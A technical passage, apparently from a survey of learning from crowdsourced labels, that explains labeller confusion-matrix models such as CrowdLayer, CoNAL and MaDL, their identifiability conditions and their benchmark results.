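The starting values of the labellers' matrices help determine which class each shared output represents. A network could use its "dog" output for cats and its "cat" output for dogs, and the predicted labels would be exactly the same if every labeller's matrix also had those two columns swapped. Because most labellers are right more often than not, starting each matrix at the identity makes it much easier for training to match the outputs to the right classes.

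The user removes the crowd layer after training, so predicting labels for new examples requires no labeller identity, and the final network is no larger than one trained on the majority vote.

Because of this removal, the loss doesn't determine how confident the shared classifier should be. In a two-class task, the network could squeeze all its shared probabilities into the range from 0.25 to 0.75, and larger weights could exactly undo the squeeze, leaving every labeller's predicted labels and the loss unchanged. The loss doesn't fully determine the boundary between the classes either, since halving every probability of class 1 can also leave the loss unchanged but would put all of them below 0.5. The classifier's confidence and boundary therefore also depend on the starting point and course of training. Rodrigues and Pereira do not prove that training finds the right solution, though later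 work has established conditions under which the true matrices can be recovered.

### Fewer or more parameters per labeller

Rodrigues and Pereira tried several versions of the correction. The simplest one for classification gives each labeller one weight per class and multiplies each shared probability by its weight. Another adds an offset for each class. They describe this version as offsets alone in the text but label it as weights plus offsets in the results tables. With eight classes, each labeller has 8 parameters with weights only, 16 with weights and offsets, and 64 with the full matrix.

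In a two-class task, the simplest version is as flexible as the full matrix. The softmax depends only on the difference between the two activations, which for the full matrix is

$$a_1 - a_2 = (W_{11} - W_{21})\,s_1 - (W_{22} - W_{12})\,s_2$$

Per-class weights give $w_1 s_1 - w_2 s_2$, so two weights can represent any labeller that the matrix's four entries can. A labeller who swaps the classes takes two negative weights.

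With more classes, the versions differ in which errors they can represent. If the shared layer gives "truck" a probability of 1, per-class weights change only the activation for "truck", and all the wrong labels remain equally likely. These weights can represent a labeller who often mislabels trucks, but representing one who mistakes trucks for automobiles requires the full matrix.

Rodrigues and Pereira report that identifiability problems begin when offsets are added to the full matrix, and they warn that needless parameters can stop the shared output from being a usable estimate of the truth. The offsets are redundant, giving the model only more ways to reach the same predictions. Because the shared probabilities sum to one, adding $b_l$ to activation $l$ has the same effect as adding $b_l$ to every weight in row $l$.

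For regression, where the target is a number such as a film rating, the shared output is a single number $\mu$. Each labeller has a scale $k_r$, an offset $b_r$ or both, and the predicted rating is

$$k_r\,\mu + b_r$$

There is no softmax, and the loss is the squared error. If the layer learns that someone rates films 1.5 points too high, training on that person's rating of 8 moves the shared output towards 6.5.

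### Five simulated labellers

The first experiment used 25,000 photographs of dogs and cats, half of them for training. Rodrigues and Pereira simulated five labellers whose error rates depended only on the true class. One answered at random, and another labelled 90% of dogs and 80% of cats as dogs.

The right-hand columns of the table are calculated rather than measured in the experiment. They show what the diagonal weights of $W_r$ should be if the shared layer were always certain and correct. In that case, the difference between the two weights in each column of $W_r$ must equal the log of the ratio of correct to wrong labels. Their sum stays at 1, its value in the identity matrix, because training raises one weight by as much as it lowers the other.

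| Labeller | Dogs labelled "dog" | Cats labelled "cat" | Expected weight, dog | Expected weight, cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 1.60 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 90% | 20% | 1.60 | −0.19 |
| 5 | 90% | 90% | 1.60 | 1.60 |

Rodrigues and Pereira compared the learned diagonal weights with the true rates and found a correlation of 0.978 for dogs and 0.992 for cats, each based on only five labellers. The weights are not probabilities, since their axes in the plots run from about −1.5 to 2.5. A high correlation shows that the weights put the labellers in the right order and on a roughly even scale, but an error rate can't be read directly from a weight.

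The network trained on the majority vote got 71.4% of the test photographs right. With the full matrix, CrowdLayer reached 80.3%, and a network trained on the true labels reached 84.9%. CrowdLayer closed about two thirds of the gap between the other two networks. The fourth labeller's habit makes the majority vote less accurate. If all five label every photograph, the vote is right for 93% of dogs but only 75% of cats.

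The three versions of CrowdLayer scored 79.5%, 79.7% and 80.3%. The differences are small, as one would expect in a two-class task, where the extra entries of the matrix add no flexibility. EM with the same network scored 80.2%, almost the same as the full matrix. The simulation favoured both methods, because the labellers' mistakes matched the models' assumptions exactly.

### Crowd workers and street scenes

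The second image experiment used labels from real workers. The pictures come from LabelMe, an open collection of annotated images, and each shows one of eight kinds of scene, such as a street, a forest or a coast. The labels come from *Learning Supervised Topic Models for Classification and Regression from Crowds* (2018), which Rodrigues and Pereira wrote with two colleagues. It reports that workers on Mechanical Turk labelled 1,000 images, with about 2.5 labels per image. The average worker was right 69.2% of the time and the majority vote 76.9%. The other 1,688 images served as the test set.

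Some of the mistakes were systematic. Several workers often labelled streets as "inside city", another of the eight classes. All three workers who labelled one street image chose "inside city", but the topic model in that work, which has a confusion matrix for each worker, still inferred "street". No weighted average of the three labels could have produced that answer. The model failed on another image because it had too little evidence about the workers who labelled it.

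Rodrigues and Pereira had only 1,000 training images, so they used features from VGG-16, an image network already trained on a much larger collection, and trained two more layers on top. The table below gives the results for both image tasks and for a text task that follows. The image-task figures are averages over 30 runs. "Doctor Net" here takes a majority vote of the heads, and "weighted Doctor Net" uses learned weights.

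| Training method | Dogs vs. Cats, accuracy (%) | LabelMe, accuracy (%) | Named entities, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71.4 | 76.7 | 0.546 |
| Labels inferred with Dawid and Skene's method | 76.8 | 80.8 | |
| EM with a deep network | 80.2 | 82.7 | 0.575 |
| Doctor Net | 79.0 | 81.9 | 0.562 |
| Weighted Doctor Net | 76.8 | 82.4 | 0.534 |
| CrowdLayer, per-class weights | 79.5 | 81.1 | 0.566 |
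| CrowdLayer, weights and offsets | 79.7 | 81.9 | 0.606 |
| CrowdLayer, full matrix | 80.3 | 83.2 | 0.624 |
| True labels | 84.9 | 90.0 | 0.725 |

On LabelMe, the network trained on the vote was about as accurate as the vote itself, so it seems to have learned the workers' shared mistakes. The full matrix closed just under half of the gap to the true labels. Here it also beat the per-class weights by two points, which is consistent with needing the off-diagonal entries to represent mistakes such as calling a street "inside city".

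CrowdLayer's accuracy is half a point higher than EM's, which is less than the typical variation between runs. The better reason to use CrowdLayer on this dataset is that it has no schedule to tune.

Rodrigues and Pereira plotted the learned matrices of six workers next to the workers' true confusion matrices, and the patterns look similar. They give no overall measure of the match for LabelMe. It would be surprising if all the matrices were accurate, because there seem to be too few labels. Estimating full confusion matrices takes at least on the order of one label per entry, according to Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*. One plotted worker is numbered 45, which suggests at least 45 workers and therefore at least 2,880 weights, but there are only about 2,550 labels.

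Starting each matrix at the identity probably helps here. If a worker labelled no picture that the network classifies as a forest, the forest column of that worker's matrix hardly changes and still gives "forest" a probability of 0.28 and each wrong label 0.10. The layer therefore defaults, sensibly, to treating an unknown worker as somewhat better than chance.

### The comparison with Doctor Net

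The full-matrix version of CrowdLayer beat both versions of Doctor Net on every dataset in the table. Rodrigues and Pereira attribute this to CrowdLayer's ability to correct a labeller's bias, which Doctor Net can only outweigh with the outputs for other labellers.

The margin over the plain version is a modest 1.3 points on both image datasets. Doctor Net does better than one might expect without a correction because each head filters out random errors before the heads vote. The first simulated labeller is right on only 60 to 70% of the photographs, but a head that learned these frequencies perfectly would choose the right class every time. The heads of the second and fifth labellers would do the same, giving the right class three of the five votes.

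The learned weights helped on LabelMe but lowered accuracy by more than two points on Dogs vs. Cats, where the results also varied much more between runs. They had clearly helped Guan and colleagues, but most of the heads in that network were trained on at least 1,000 photographs. The crowd datasets differ from that setting, and Rodrigues and Pereira used their own implementation of Doctor Net, so the comparison doesn't show which method would be better for a panel of physicians.

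### Film ratings and names in text

For the regression test, workers read film reviews and guessed how many points out of ten the reviewer had given the film. Each of the 1,500 training reviews received about five guesses from a pool of 137 workers. Another 3,506 reviews served as the test set. Workers rated about 55 reviews each on average, but the number varied widely. The table shows the average size of the error in points and the share of the variance in the true ratings that the model explains ($R^2$).

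| Training method | Average error (points) | $R^2$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the workers' ratings | 1.215 | 31.5 |
| EM | 1.201 | 33.0 |
| Doctor Net | 1.270 | 26.8 |
| Weighted Doctor Net | 1.261 | 27.6 |
| CrowdLayer, scale only | 1.228 | 30.6 |
| CrowdLayer, scale and offset | 1.163 | 37.1 |
| CrowdLayer, offset only | 1.130 | 39.3 |
| True ratings | 1.050 | 46.0 |

The best version has one parameter per worker, an offset, and closes about half the gap between the mean ratings and the true ones. Adding a scale made the results worse, in line with the warning about needless parameters. A scale alone was slightly worse than averaging the ratings. It cannot represent a worker who rates good and bad films alike one point too high. The learned offsets had a correlation of 0.873 with the workers' true biases, which Rodrigues and Pereira measured as the average difference between each worker's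 ratings and the true ones. With so many workers, this is better evidence than the two higher correlations from the simulation.

Doctor Net did worse than the mean here. Guan and colleagues designed it only for classification, so Rodrigues and Pereira had to devise the regression version. A worker with few ratings also provides little data for training a whole head.

In the last experiment, 47 workers had marked the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in 5,985 sentences from a standard news dataset. The test set had 3,250 sentences. The F1 score in the earlier table combines precision, the share of marked names that are correct, with recall, the share of real names that the model finds. The gain over the vote came from recall, which rose from 0.464 to 0.593, while precision stayed at about 0.66. This is probably because workers overlook names, and a vote drops any name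 that most of them missed. CrowdLayer can learn that a careless worker's failure to mark a word is only weak evidence that the word isn't a name.

An older model by Rodrigues, Pereira and a third colleague, which does not use a deep network, scored almost the same on this task, with an F1 of 0.626, but took several hours to train, compared with minutes for CrowdLayer. EM could run only with a simplification that treated the words of a sentence as independent once their labels were known, and it scored 0.575.

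These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The networks were small even for 2018, and Rodrigues and Pereira chose the one for Dogs vs. Cats using true labels, which a user with only crowd labels would not have. Later rankings also depend heavily on such choices. In a comparison by Herde and colleagues on a set of news stories, CrowdLayer came first when all methods used default settings, but fifth after tuning. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, ran it without tuning and found that it beat the majority vote on four of six datasets, sometimes narrowly.

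## When the learned confusion matrices are the true ones

In CrowdLayer and similar models, the labels constrain the classifier and the labellers' matrices only in combination, so even a perfect fit to everyone's labels doesn't guarantee that either is right. A model is identifiable if the data allow only one solution, apart from renaming the classes. Identifiability matters to anyone who reads the matrices as a record of how people label. It also matters to users who keep only the classifier, because a wrong matrix means the classifier is wrong too.

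### Different solutions that fit the same labels

Consider the plain confusion layer, where the predicted label of person $j$ is $\Theta^{(j)}p(x)$ and the entries of each matrix are probabilities. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$\Theta^{(j)}\,p(x) = \big(\Theta^{(j)}Q\big)\big(Q^{-1}p(x)\big)$$

If the true matrices and the true classifier fit the labels, then for any invertible $Q$, the matrices $\Theta^{(j)}Q$ and the classifier $Q^{-1}p(x)$ fit them equally well, as long as both still contain valid probabilities.

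Suppose there are two classes, every example clearly belongs to one of them, and the only labeller, A, has a confusion matrix with columns (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). The table shows three of the infinitely many solutions. The last column gives the trace, which is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. For the true matrix it is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7.

| Solution | Classifier's output, class 1 | Classifier's output, class 2 | Columns of A's matrix | Trace |
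|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) | 1.70 |
| Classifier learns some of A's errors | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.94, 0.06) and (0.12, 0.88) | 1.82 |
| Classifier learns all of A's errors | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.8) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2.00 |

All three predict that A will say "class 1" for 90% of the examples in class 1 and 20% of those in class 2. They therefore have the same loss, and more labels from A would not help tell them apart.

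The classifier that copies A still picks the right class for clear examples, so copying mostly harms its calibration. It also misclassifies some borderline examples. If the true probability of class 1 is $q$, the classifier outputs $0.2 + 0.7q$, which passes one half at $q = 0.43$ instead of 0.5. If a labeller got most of a class wrong, a classifier that copied them would too.

A second labeller narrows the choice. Suppose labeller B's true matrix has the columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.9). If the classifier copied A completely, the top row of B's learned matrix would have to be (0.79, −0.07) to fit B's labels. Probabilities can't be negative, so this rules out the complete copy, though not every partial one. CrowdLayer doesn't rule out the complete copy this way, because its weights can be any real numbers.

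### Choosing the least accurate labellers

Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, add a penalty to the loss that picks out the true solution under certain conditions. With hats for estimated matrices, they minimise

$$L + \lambda \sum_j \text{tr}\big(\hat\Theta^{(j)}\big)$$

When the classes are equally common, the trace divided by the number of classes is the labeller's accuracy. Among labellers who could have produced the observed labels, the penalty is therefore lowest for the least accurate. In the example above, it is lower for the true matrix, which has a trace of 1.7, than for the identity, which has a trace of 2.

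The proof for a single labeller uses the classifier's own confusion matrix $P$, whose "truck" column holds the shares of trucks that the classifier calls a truck, an automobile and so on. If the model fits the labels perfectly, then $\hat\Theta P = \Theta$. The true probability that the labeller calls a truck a truck is then a weighted average of the "truck" row of the estimated matrix $\hat\Theta$, with weights from the "truck" column of $P$. If the diagonal entry is the largest in that row, the average cannot exceed it. This holds for every class, so no solution has a smaller trace than the true matrix $\Theta$. The two traces are equal only if the classifier is always right, because only then is all the weight on the diagonal entries.

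The proof requires the true and estimated matrices to be diagonally dominant, meaning each label must be more likely for its own class than for any other class. With several labellers, it is enough for the average matrix to have this property. All labellers share the same classifier, so applying the proof to the average matrix shows that the classifier is correct, and each labeller's matrix must then be correct too. This holds even for a labeller who names every class wrongly, as long as the others keep the average matrix diagonally dominant. Tanno and colleagues start all the matrices at the identity to encourage dominance in the estimates.

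The condition can hold even when most labels are wrong. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Tanno and colleagues simulated five labellers who were right with probability $p$ and otherwise replaced each digit with one particular wrong digit, chosen separately for each labeller. The average matrix was diagonally dominant at $p = 0.3$ but not at $p = 0.25$. This would happen if, for some digit, two of the five labellers had the same wrong replacement. The corresponding entry in the average matrix would then be 2 × 0.7 / 5 = 0.28 at $p = 0.3$, just below the diagonal entry of 0.3, and 2 × 0.75 / 5 = 0.30 at $p = 0.25$, above the diagonal entry of 0.25. Accuracy fell steeply for all the methods they tested once dominance failed.

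They also simulated four very different labellers for CIFAR-10. One guessed at random part of the time, one mixed up similar things such as cats and dogs, one confused classes next to each other in the list, and one used the wrong names. On average, 45% of the labels were right. The table gives the trained classifiers' percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | All four labels per image | One label per image |
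|---|---|---|
| Confusion layers with trace penalty | 81.2 | 77.7 |
| Confusion layers without penalty | 80.3 | 76.3 |
| Model-bootstrapped EM | 73.3 | 56.0 |
| EM as in Raykar and colleagues | 70.5 | 53.4 |
| Doctor Net with learned weights | 60.1 | 58.0 |
| Ordinary network on the vote or the single label | 52.3 | 36.0 |

The method lost little accuracy with only a quarter of the labels. EM did much worse with one label per image. It starts from the vote, which is then just that label, so every labeller seems perfect and the matrices stay at the identity. Model-bootstrapped EM (Khetan et al., 2018) avoids this by comparing the labels with the network's predictions.

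The penalty added only about one point of accuracy, so most of the advantage over EM came from training the matrices and the classifier together by gradient descent. Tanno and colleagues suspect that deep networks are robust enough to label noise to find nearly the right solution without the penalty. It also cut the matrices' average error by almost half with four labels per image and by a sixth with one. On the digits, the penalty helped more when the labels were worse. Its strength hardly mattered between 0.001 and 0.1, but a penalty that outweighs the cross-entropy makes the labellers look worse than they are.

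A test with real labellers used ultrasound images of the heart, each showing one of six standard views. Six sonographers and two people without training labelled 240,000 training images between them, with each person labelling only some of the images. The estimated matrices separated the experts from the two novices and showed that even experts confuse two of the views. The classifier was more accurate than one trained with model-bootstrapped EM. The reference labels came from three more experienced sonographers, and Tanno and colleagues kept only images on which all three agreed. This excludes many hard images, for which a fixed matrix is least likely to describe how people label.

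### When the examples themselves are ambiguous

The proof also assumes that every example has one definite class. Suppose instead that the images are blurred, so that the true class probabilities are (0.8, 0.2) for half of them and (0.2, 0.8) for the rest. Labeller A then says "class 1" with probability 0.76 for the first half and 0.34 for the rest. A classifier that assigns probability 1 to one class for every image can fit these labels too, if A's matrix has the columns (0.76, 0.24) and (0.34, 0.66). The trace of this matrix is 1.42, which is lower than the true 1.7, so the trace penalty would favour this solution, and the ambiguity of the images would be counted as errors by A.

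The classifier can absorb the labellers' errors, or the confusion matrices can absorb the uncertainty of the examples. *Deep Learning from Crowdsourced Labels* (Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu, 2023) gives conditions that rule out both without a penalty term in the training loss.

1. For each class there is a near-specialist, a labeller who gives that label to almost everything in the class and almost never to anything else. A truck specialist recognises trucks but may confuse automobiles with ships as often as they like.
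2. For each class there is at least one example that almost certainly belongs to it.

The simplest case has perfect specialists, completely certain examples and unlimited labels. In the truck specialist's matrix, the row for the label "truck" has a 1 in the truck column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the matrix by $Q$ therefore makes the truck row of $Q$ a row of the estimated matrix, so that row can't contain negative numbers. For an example that is certainly a truck, the alternative classifier $Q^{-1}p(x)$ outputs the truck column of $Q^{-1}$, which can't contain negative numbers either. If every class has a specialist and a completely certain example, neither $Q$ nor its inverse has any negative entry. This is only possible if $Q$ has a single non-zero entry in each row and column. The columns of $Q$ must sum to one, so those entries are all 1 and $Q$ can only rename the classes.

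This is a weaker demand on the labellers than having one person who is an expert on everything. Ibrahim and colleagues also prove a version for limited data and missing labels, in which the error shrinks as the number of labels grows and as the specialists and certain examples get closer to perfect. That version is of little use for estimating how much data a project needs, because the number of labels it requires grows at least with the cube of the number of labellers times the square of the number of classes. For LabelMe, with 59 workers and eight classes, that product is over 13 million, but the dataset has only about 2,550 labels. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so 13 million is not a literal requirement, but it shows how far the theory is from practice.

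### Why the labellers need not be independent

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Ibrahim and colleagues were surprised to find that their guarantee doesn't need this assumption. The loss has a separate term for each label. With enough data, the average of a term is lowest when the model correctly predicts the label probabilities of the person who gave that label, whatever labels other people give. If one worker copies everything from another, the model should learn the same matrix for both, and the copies add no information but don't change the solution.

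Copies of a bad labeller can still do harm when the assumptions behind the guarantee fail or labels are scarce, because 90 copies contribute 90 times to the loss. *Multi-annotator Deep Learning* cites a 2019 proof by Cao and colleagues that maximum-likelihood training fails when labellers are strongly correlated. The guarantee requires each labeller's errors to depend only on the class. If everybody mistakes a bird for an aeroplane because it is tiny, the labellers are correlated, but the more serious problem is that a fixed confusion matrix can't describe errors that depend on the bird's size.

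### Two penalties that pull in opposite directions

Specialists may be missing, or the examples may all be somewhat ambiguous. Ibrahim and colleagues show that one of the two conditions can then be dropped, provided that the other side of the model is varied enough and a suitable penalty selects the solution. Let $F$ be the table of the classifier's outputs, with a column for each example, and let $W$ be all the labellers' matrices stacked on top of each other. The penalties are

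$$-\lambda \log\det\big(FF^{\top}\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad -\lambda \log\det\big(W^{\top}W\big)$$

The determinant of $FF^{\top}$ is large when the classifier's outputs are confident and varied. In the example with labeller A, the classifier that copies all of A's errors has a determinant 0.49 times that of the true classifier, so the penalty on $F$ favours the true classifier. The determinant of $W^{\top}W$ is large when the labellers respond very differently to different classes, that is, when they are informative.

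Replacing the true solution with another that fits equally well multiplies one determinant by some number and divides the other by the same number, so anything that improves one penalty worsens the other. The penalty on $F$ assigns as much of the confusion as possible to the labellers, like the trace penalty, and is right if some examples are clear. The penalty on $W$ assigns as much as possible to the examples. With only labeller A, it would give the identity matrix, which is wrong. The penalty on $W$ works if there are specialists or near-specialists, because their matrices can't become more accurate without negative entries.

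The exact condition for "varied enough" comes from matrix factorisation and is weaker than requiring near-specialists or near-certain examples. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend the penalty on $F$ when there are many examples and the one on $W$ when there are many labellers but few examples.

### Five weak labellers

Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits from MNIST, using machine-learning models as labellers. The hardest setting used five labellers, each trained on only 100 to 500 images, so none was likely to be a specialist. Each labelled a random tenth of the images. The table shows the final classifier's accuracy, averaged over five trials.

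| Training method | 5,000 images (%) | 10,000 images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 83.1 |
| CrowdLayer | 51.3 | 53.1 |
| CoNAL | 44.8 | 39.4 |
| Confusion layers with trace penalty | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| Confusion layers without penalty | 71.7 | 60.3 |
| Confusion layers with penalty on $W$ | 77.8 | 82.4 |
| Confusion layers with penalty on $F$ | 85.9 | 87.2 |

CrowdLayer scored more than 30 points below the majority vote. Doubling the number of images hardly changed the gap, which suggests that the method was finding the wrong solution and not just short of data. Constraining the matrix entries to be probabilities recovered about 20 points with 5,000 images but only seven with 10,000. The penalty on $F$ recovered the rest and beat the majority vote by 2.5 points with 5,000 images and 4.1 with 10,000.

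"Majority vote" is a slightly misleading name here, because few images have more than one label. With five labellers who each cover a tenth of the images, about 59% of the images have no label, and four fifths of the rest have exactly one. The network was in effect learning from raw labels. That works well if the errors are scattered, as Guan and colleagues had found with random errors on the same digits, so a method with labeller matrices could do only a little better and might do much worse.

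The same experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, gave different results. With 5,000 images, CrowdLayer scored 64.7%, the vote 62.0% and the penalty on $F$ 80.6%. So CrowdLayer does not always fail with few weak labellers, but its accuracy is hard to predict. In an easier setting with 1,000 digits and 15 labellers, some of them experts, the penalty on $W$ scored 81.0%, the penalty on $F$ 79.9% and the vote 79.0%. The theory predicts this order, but the differences are no larger than the variation between trials.

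### How many labels an example needs

All these guarantees rely on one classifier having to fit many examples. Without that link between examples, a problem with $C$ classes needs at least $2C - 1$ labels per example, according to *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023). That is three labels for two classes and 15 for the eight classes of LabelMe, which averages about 2.5 labels per example.

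*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026), the newest result, shows that with two classes, a rough classifier can replace a missing third labeller. Three informative labellers are enough to recover the true confusion matrices without a classifier. Two are not, because their labels give only three measurable quantities (how often each says "positive", and how often both do) for five unknowns (two error rates per labeller and the share of positives). Hanada and Futami split the examples into those with low and high scores from an existing classifier. This gives six measurements for six unknowns, since the only new unknown is the share of positives in the second group. Both groups may contain both classes, as long as their shares of positives differ.

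Labellers A and B from above can serve as an example, with class 1 as "positive". Suppose the low-score group has 20% positives and the high-score group 70%, though nobody knows this. A will label 34% of the low group and 69% of the high group positive, a difference of 0.35. B will label 22% and 52% positive, a difference of 0.30. Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the unknown shares of positives. In each group $g$, the covariance of the two people's labels measures how much more often they both say "positive" than they would by chance, and

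$$\frac{\text{covariance in group } g}{0.35 \times 0.30} = \frac{\mu_g(1-\mu_g)}{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}$$

The left-hand side, computed from the labels, is 0.64 for the low group and 0.84 for the high group. Only two pairs of shares satisfy both equations. One is 0.2 and 0.7, and the other is the mirror image, 0.8 and 0.3, which would require both people to be wrong more often than chance. If we assume they aren't, the shares are 0.2 and 0.7, and the error rates can be calculated from them.

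Unlike the guarantee of Ibrahim and colleagues, this method needs independent errors. It attributes all the covariance within a group to the true class, so if A and B tend to make the same mistakes, they will look more accurate than they are.

Hanada and Futami use the error rates to repair calibration, which CrowdLayer's loss leaves undetermined. They replace each label, coded as 1 or 0, with

$$\frac{\text{label} - a}{b - a}$$

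where $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities that the person says "positive" for a negative and for a positive example. For labeller A, a "positive" counts as 1.14 and a "negative" as −0.29. These values average exactly 1 over the positive examples and 0 over the negative ones. A user can therefore compare a classifier's stated probabilities with the corrected labels as if they were the truth. Hanada and Futami found that adjusting a classifier to the uncorrected labels can make its calibration worse.

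### Errors that labellers share

Chu, Ma and Wang (2021), in *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions*, looked at how many real workers make the same kinds of mistake. In LabelMe, 61.0% of the workers had labelled a street as "inside city" and 44.1% had labelled open country as forest. In Music, a set of short clips in ten genres, 63.6% had labelled metal as rock. These are percentages of workers, not of images or clips, so they don't mean that most streets have the wrong label.

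Their model, CoNAL, gives each labeller an individual layer like CrowdLayer's and adds a common layer for everyone. Let $g(x)$ be the common layer's prediction and $r^{(j)}(x)$ the individual one. The predicted label of person $j$ is

$$\omega_j(x)\, g(x) + \big(1-\omega_j(x)\big)\, r^{(j)}(x)$$

The weight $\omega$ is the probability that the labeller follows the common confusion for this example. A small extra network computes it by turning the example and the labeller's identity number into two lists of numbers, normalising them and passing their inner product through a sigmoid, which gives a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the common layer gives a street the label "inside city" with probability 0.6 and the labeller's own layer gives it that label with probability 0.1. The predicted probability is then 0.45 at a weight of 0.7 and 0.25 at a weight of 0.3.

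If the weight depended only on the person, then with proper confusion matrices each person's mixture would be another fixed confusion matrix. The model could share what it learns about common mistakes across workers with few labels, but it couldn't represent anything new. Because the weight can also change with the example, the model can assign more probability to the common mistake for a tiny bird than for a large one. If normalising means scaling both lists to length one, this change is limited, because the inner product lies between −1 and 1 and the weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so both layers always contribute.

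Separating common from individual mistakes creates another identifiability problem, because either kind of layer can represent the same mistakes. Chu and colleagues add a term that rewards differences between the common layer and the individual ones, which raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.1% on LabelMe and from 82.1% to 84.1% on Music. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) reports that without this term, the individual layers tend to collapse onto the common one. The term makes the layers differ, but it doesn't ensure that the common layer contains the mistakes labellers share.

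In simulations with 30 labellers on CIFAR-10, CoNAL beat the other methods whenever the labellers had mistakes in common, and about equalled them when there were none. This is weak evidence, because the simulation drew its weights from the same formula the model uses. On the real images, the improvement was largest for open country, as expected. CoNAL was right on 67.2% of those images and the best competitor on 54.2%.

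### Errors that depend on the example

*Multi-annotator Deep Learning* introduces MaDL, a model that computes a separate confusion matrix for every pair of labeller and example. One network turns the labeller into a vector of 16 numbers, and another does the same for the example. A third network combines the two vectors and outputs the matrix. The same labeller can therefore have one matrix for a sharp photograph and another for a blurred one.

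This flexibility means that the labels alone don't identify the true matrices. Suppose every column of a person's matrix for an example equals that person's label probabilities for that example. The predicted label probabilities are then correct whatever the classifier outputs, so the labels provide no training signal for the classifier. Adding labellers doesn't help, because each of their matrices can take the same form. MaDL has no penalty against this and relies instead on its starting point, where every labeller is right 80% of the time and the remaining 20% is spread evenly over the other classes. Early in training, the easiest way to fit the labels is therefore to improve the classifier.

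MaDL also gives less weight to people who label alike. Each labeller's weight is inversely proportional to how crowded the region around their vector is. If eight people formed three tight groups of four, three and one, each group would get a third of the total weight, so the person alone would count four times as much as a member of the largest group. This stops a large group of amateurs from outvoting one expert, but the weight depends on how unusual a person's labelling is, not on their skill, so an unusual spammer benefits as much as the expert.

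In a test with ten varied labellers and 90 identical ones who guessed at random, the weights worked as intended, and MaDL outperformed the other methods. CoNAL's performance dropped sharply. When the copied labellers were instead an adversarial one and two specialised ones, the weights made no consistent difference. On CIFAR-10, MaDL scored 87.5% with the weights and 87.8% without them.

In ablations on the real data, a fixed matrix with only its diagonal free scored 81.1% on LabelMe's street scenes, a full fixed matrix 85.9% and a full matrix that depends on the image 86.7%. Modelling which classes a worker confuses thus added almost five points, while letting those confusions vary by image added less than one. On Music, the same three versions scored 72.0%, 72.5% and 74.3%. Letting the matrix depend on the example helped more with predicting when a labeller would err. On a dataset of printed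 letters, with simulated labellers whose skill varied between kinds of example, it raised the balanced accuracy of those predictions from 0.61 to 0.70 (0.5 is chance) but improved the classifier by only 0.2 points.

The extra flexibility of example-dependent matrices can be a disadvantage when training data are few. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) reports that its method with fixed matrices beat existing example-dependent ones in this setting, especially on LabelMe. The method also learned from related tasks with clean labels, so the choice of matrix is only part of the explanation.

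### Three sets of results on the same data

All the methods in this section have been run on LabelMe and Music, but the scores differ a lot between publications. Each cell below gives the accuracy on LabelMe and then on Music, in percent.

| Training method | Ibrahim and colleagues | Chu and colleagues | *Multi-annotator Deep Learning* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.6 / 63.4 | 79.8 / 72.5 | 81.0 / 64.6 |
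| CrowdLayer | 81.4 / 65.5 | 83.3 / 81.5 | 85.7 / 67.5 |
| Trace penalty | 80.9 / 66.4 | 82.8 / 79.1 | 84.3 / 70.5 |
| Penalty on $W$ | 81.6 / 66.5 | | |
| Penalty on $F$ | 85.9 / 67.1 | | |
| CoNAL | 81.7 / 60.9 | 87.1 / 84.1 | 86.6 / 70.8 |
| MaDL | | | 86.7 / 74.3 |
| True labels | | | 91.4 / 78.5 |

CoNAL's accuracy on Music ranges from 60.9%, below the vote, to 84.1%, above what another group achieved with the true labels. The networks and their settings evidently affect accuracy more than the choice of labeller model does, so only comparisons within a column mean much. Within each column, CrowdLayer and the trace penalty beat the vote on both datasets, and each publication's new method came first on LabelMe.

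On LabelMe, the penalty on $F$ improved the model by 5.5 points over using no penalty, while the penalty on $W$ improved it by 1.2. LabelMe has 59 workers and only 1,000 training images, so following Ibrahim and colleagues' rule of thumb would have meant choosing the penalty on $W$, which helped less. Relative to the vote, their model without a penalty did far better on LabelMe than on the digits. They attribute this to the larger number of workers, which makes it more likely that each class has a near-specialist.

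### A few exceptional examples

One can assume that most examples follow fixed confusion matrices and a few do not, which is a compromise between using the same matrices for every example and using new ones for each. Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2024), in *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*, allow a correction to any example's predicted labels but limit how many examples can have one.

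With a single labeller, this can't work, because a flexible classifier can copy the labels of the exceptional examples along with the rest. With several labellers, the exceptions can become visible. If five people choose among ten classes, each example has 50 label probabilities. When the matrices are the same for every example, these probabilities are always a mixture of the same ten lists of 50 numbers, one list for each true class. An example that people label unusually will probably not fit any such mixture. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, given enough labels, their method then finds exactly the exceptional examples and recovers the classifier. The proof also requires either specialists and clear examples for each class, or a further penalty on the matrices.

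The proof does not cover exceptions that fit a mixture, and these include some of the most common shared mistakes. If a bird is so small that every labeller responds to it as they do to aeroplanes, its 50 probabilities are the same as an aeroplane's. More labellers of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Finding it requires someone who can still tell that it is a bird, or a classifier that has learned from other pictures what small birds look like.

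## Tests against majority voting on real crowd labels

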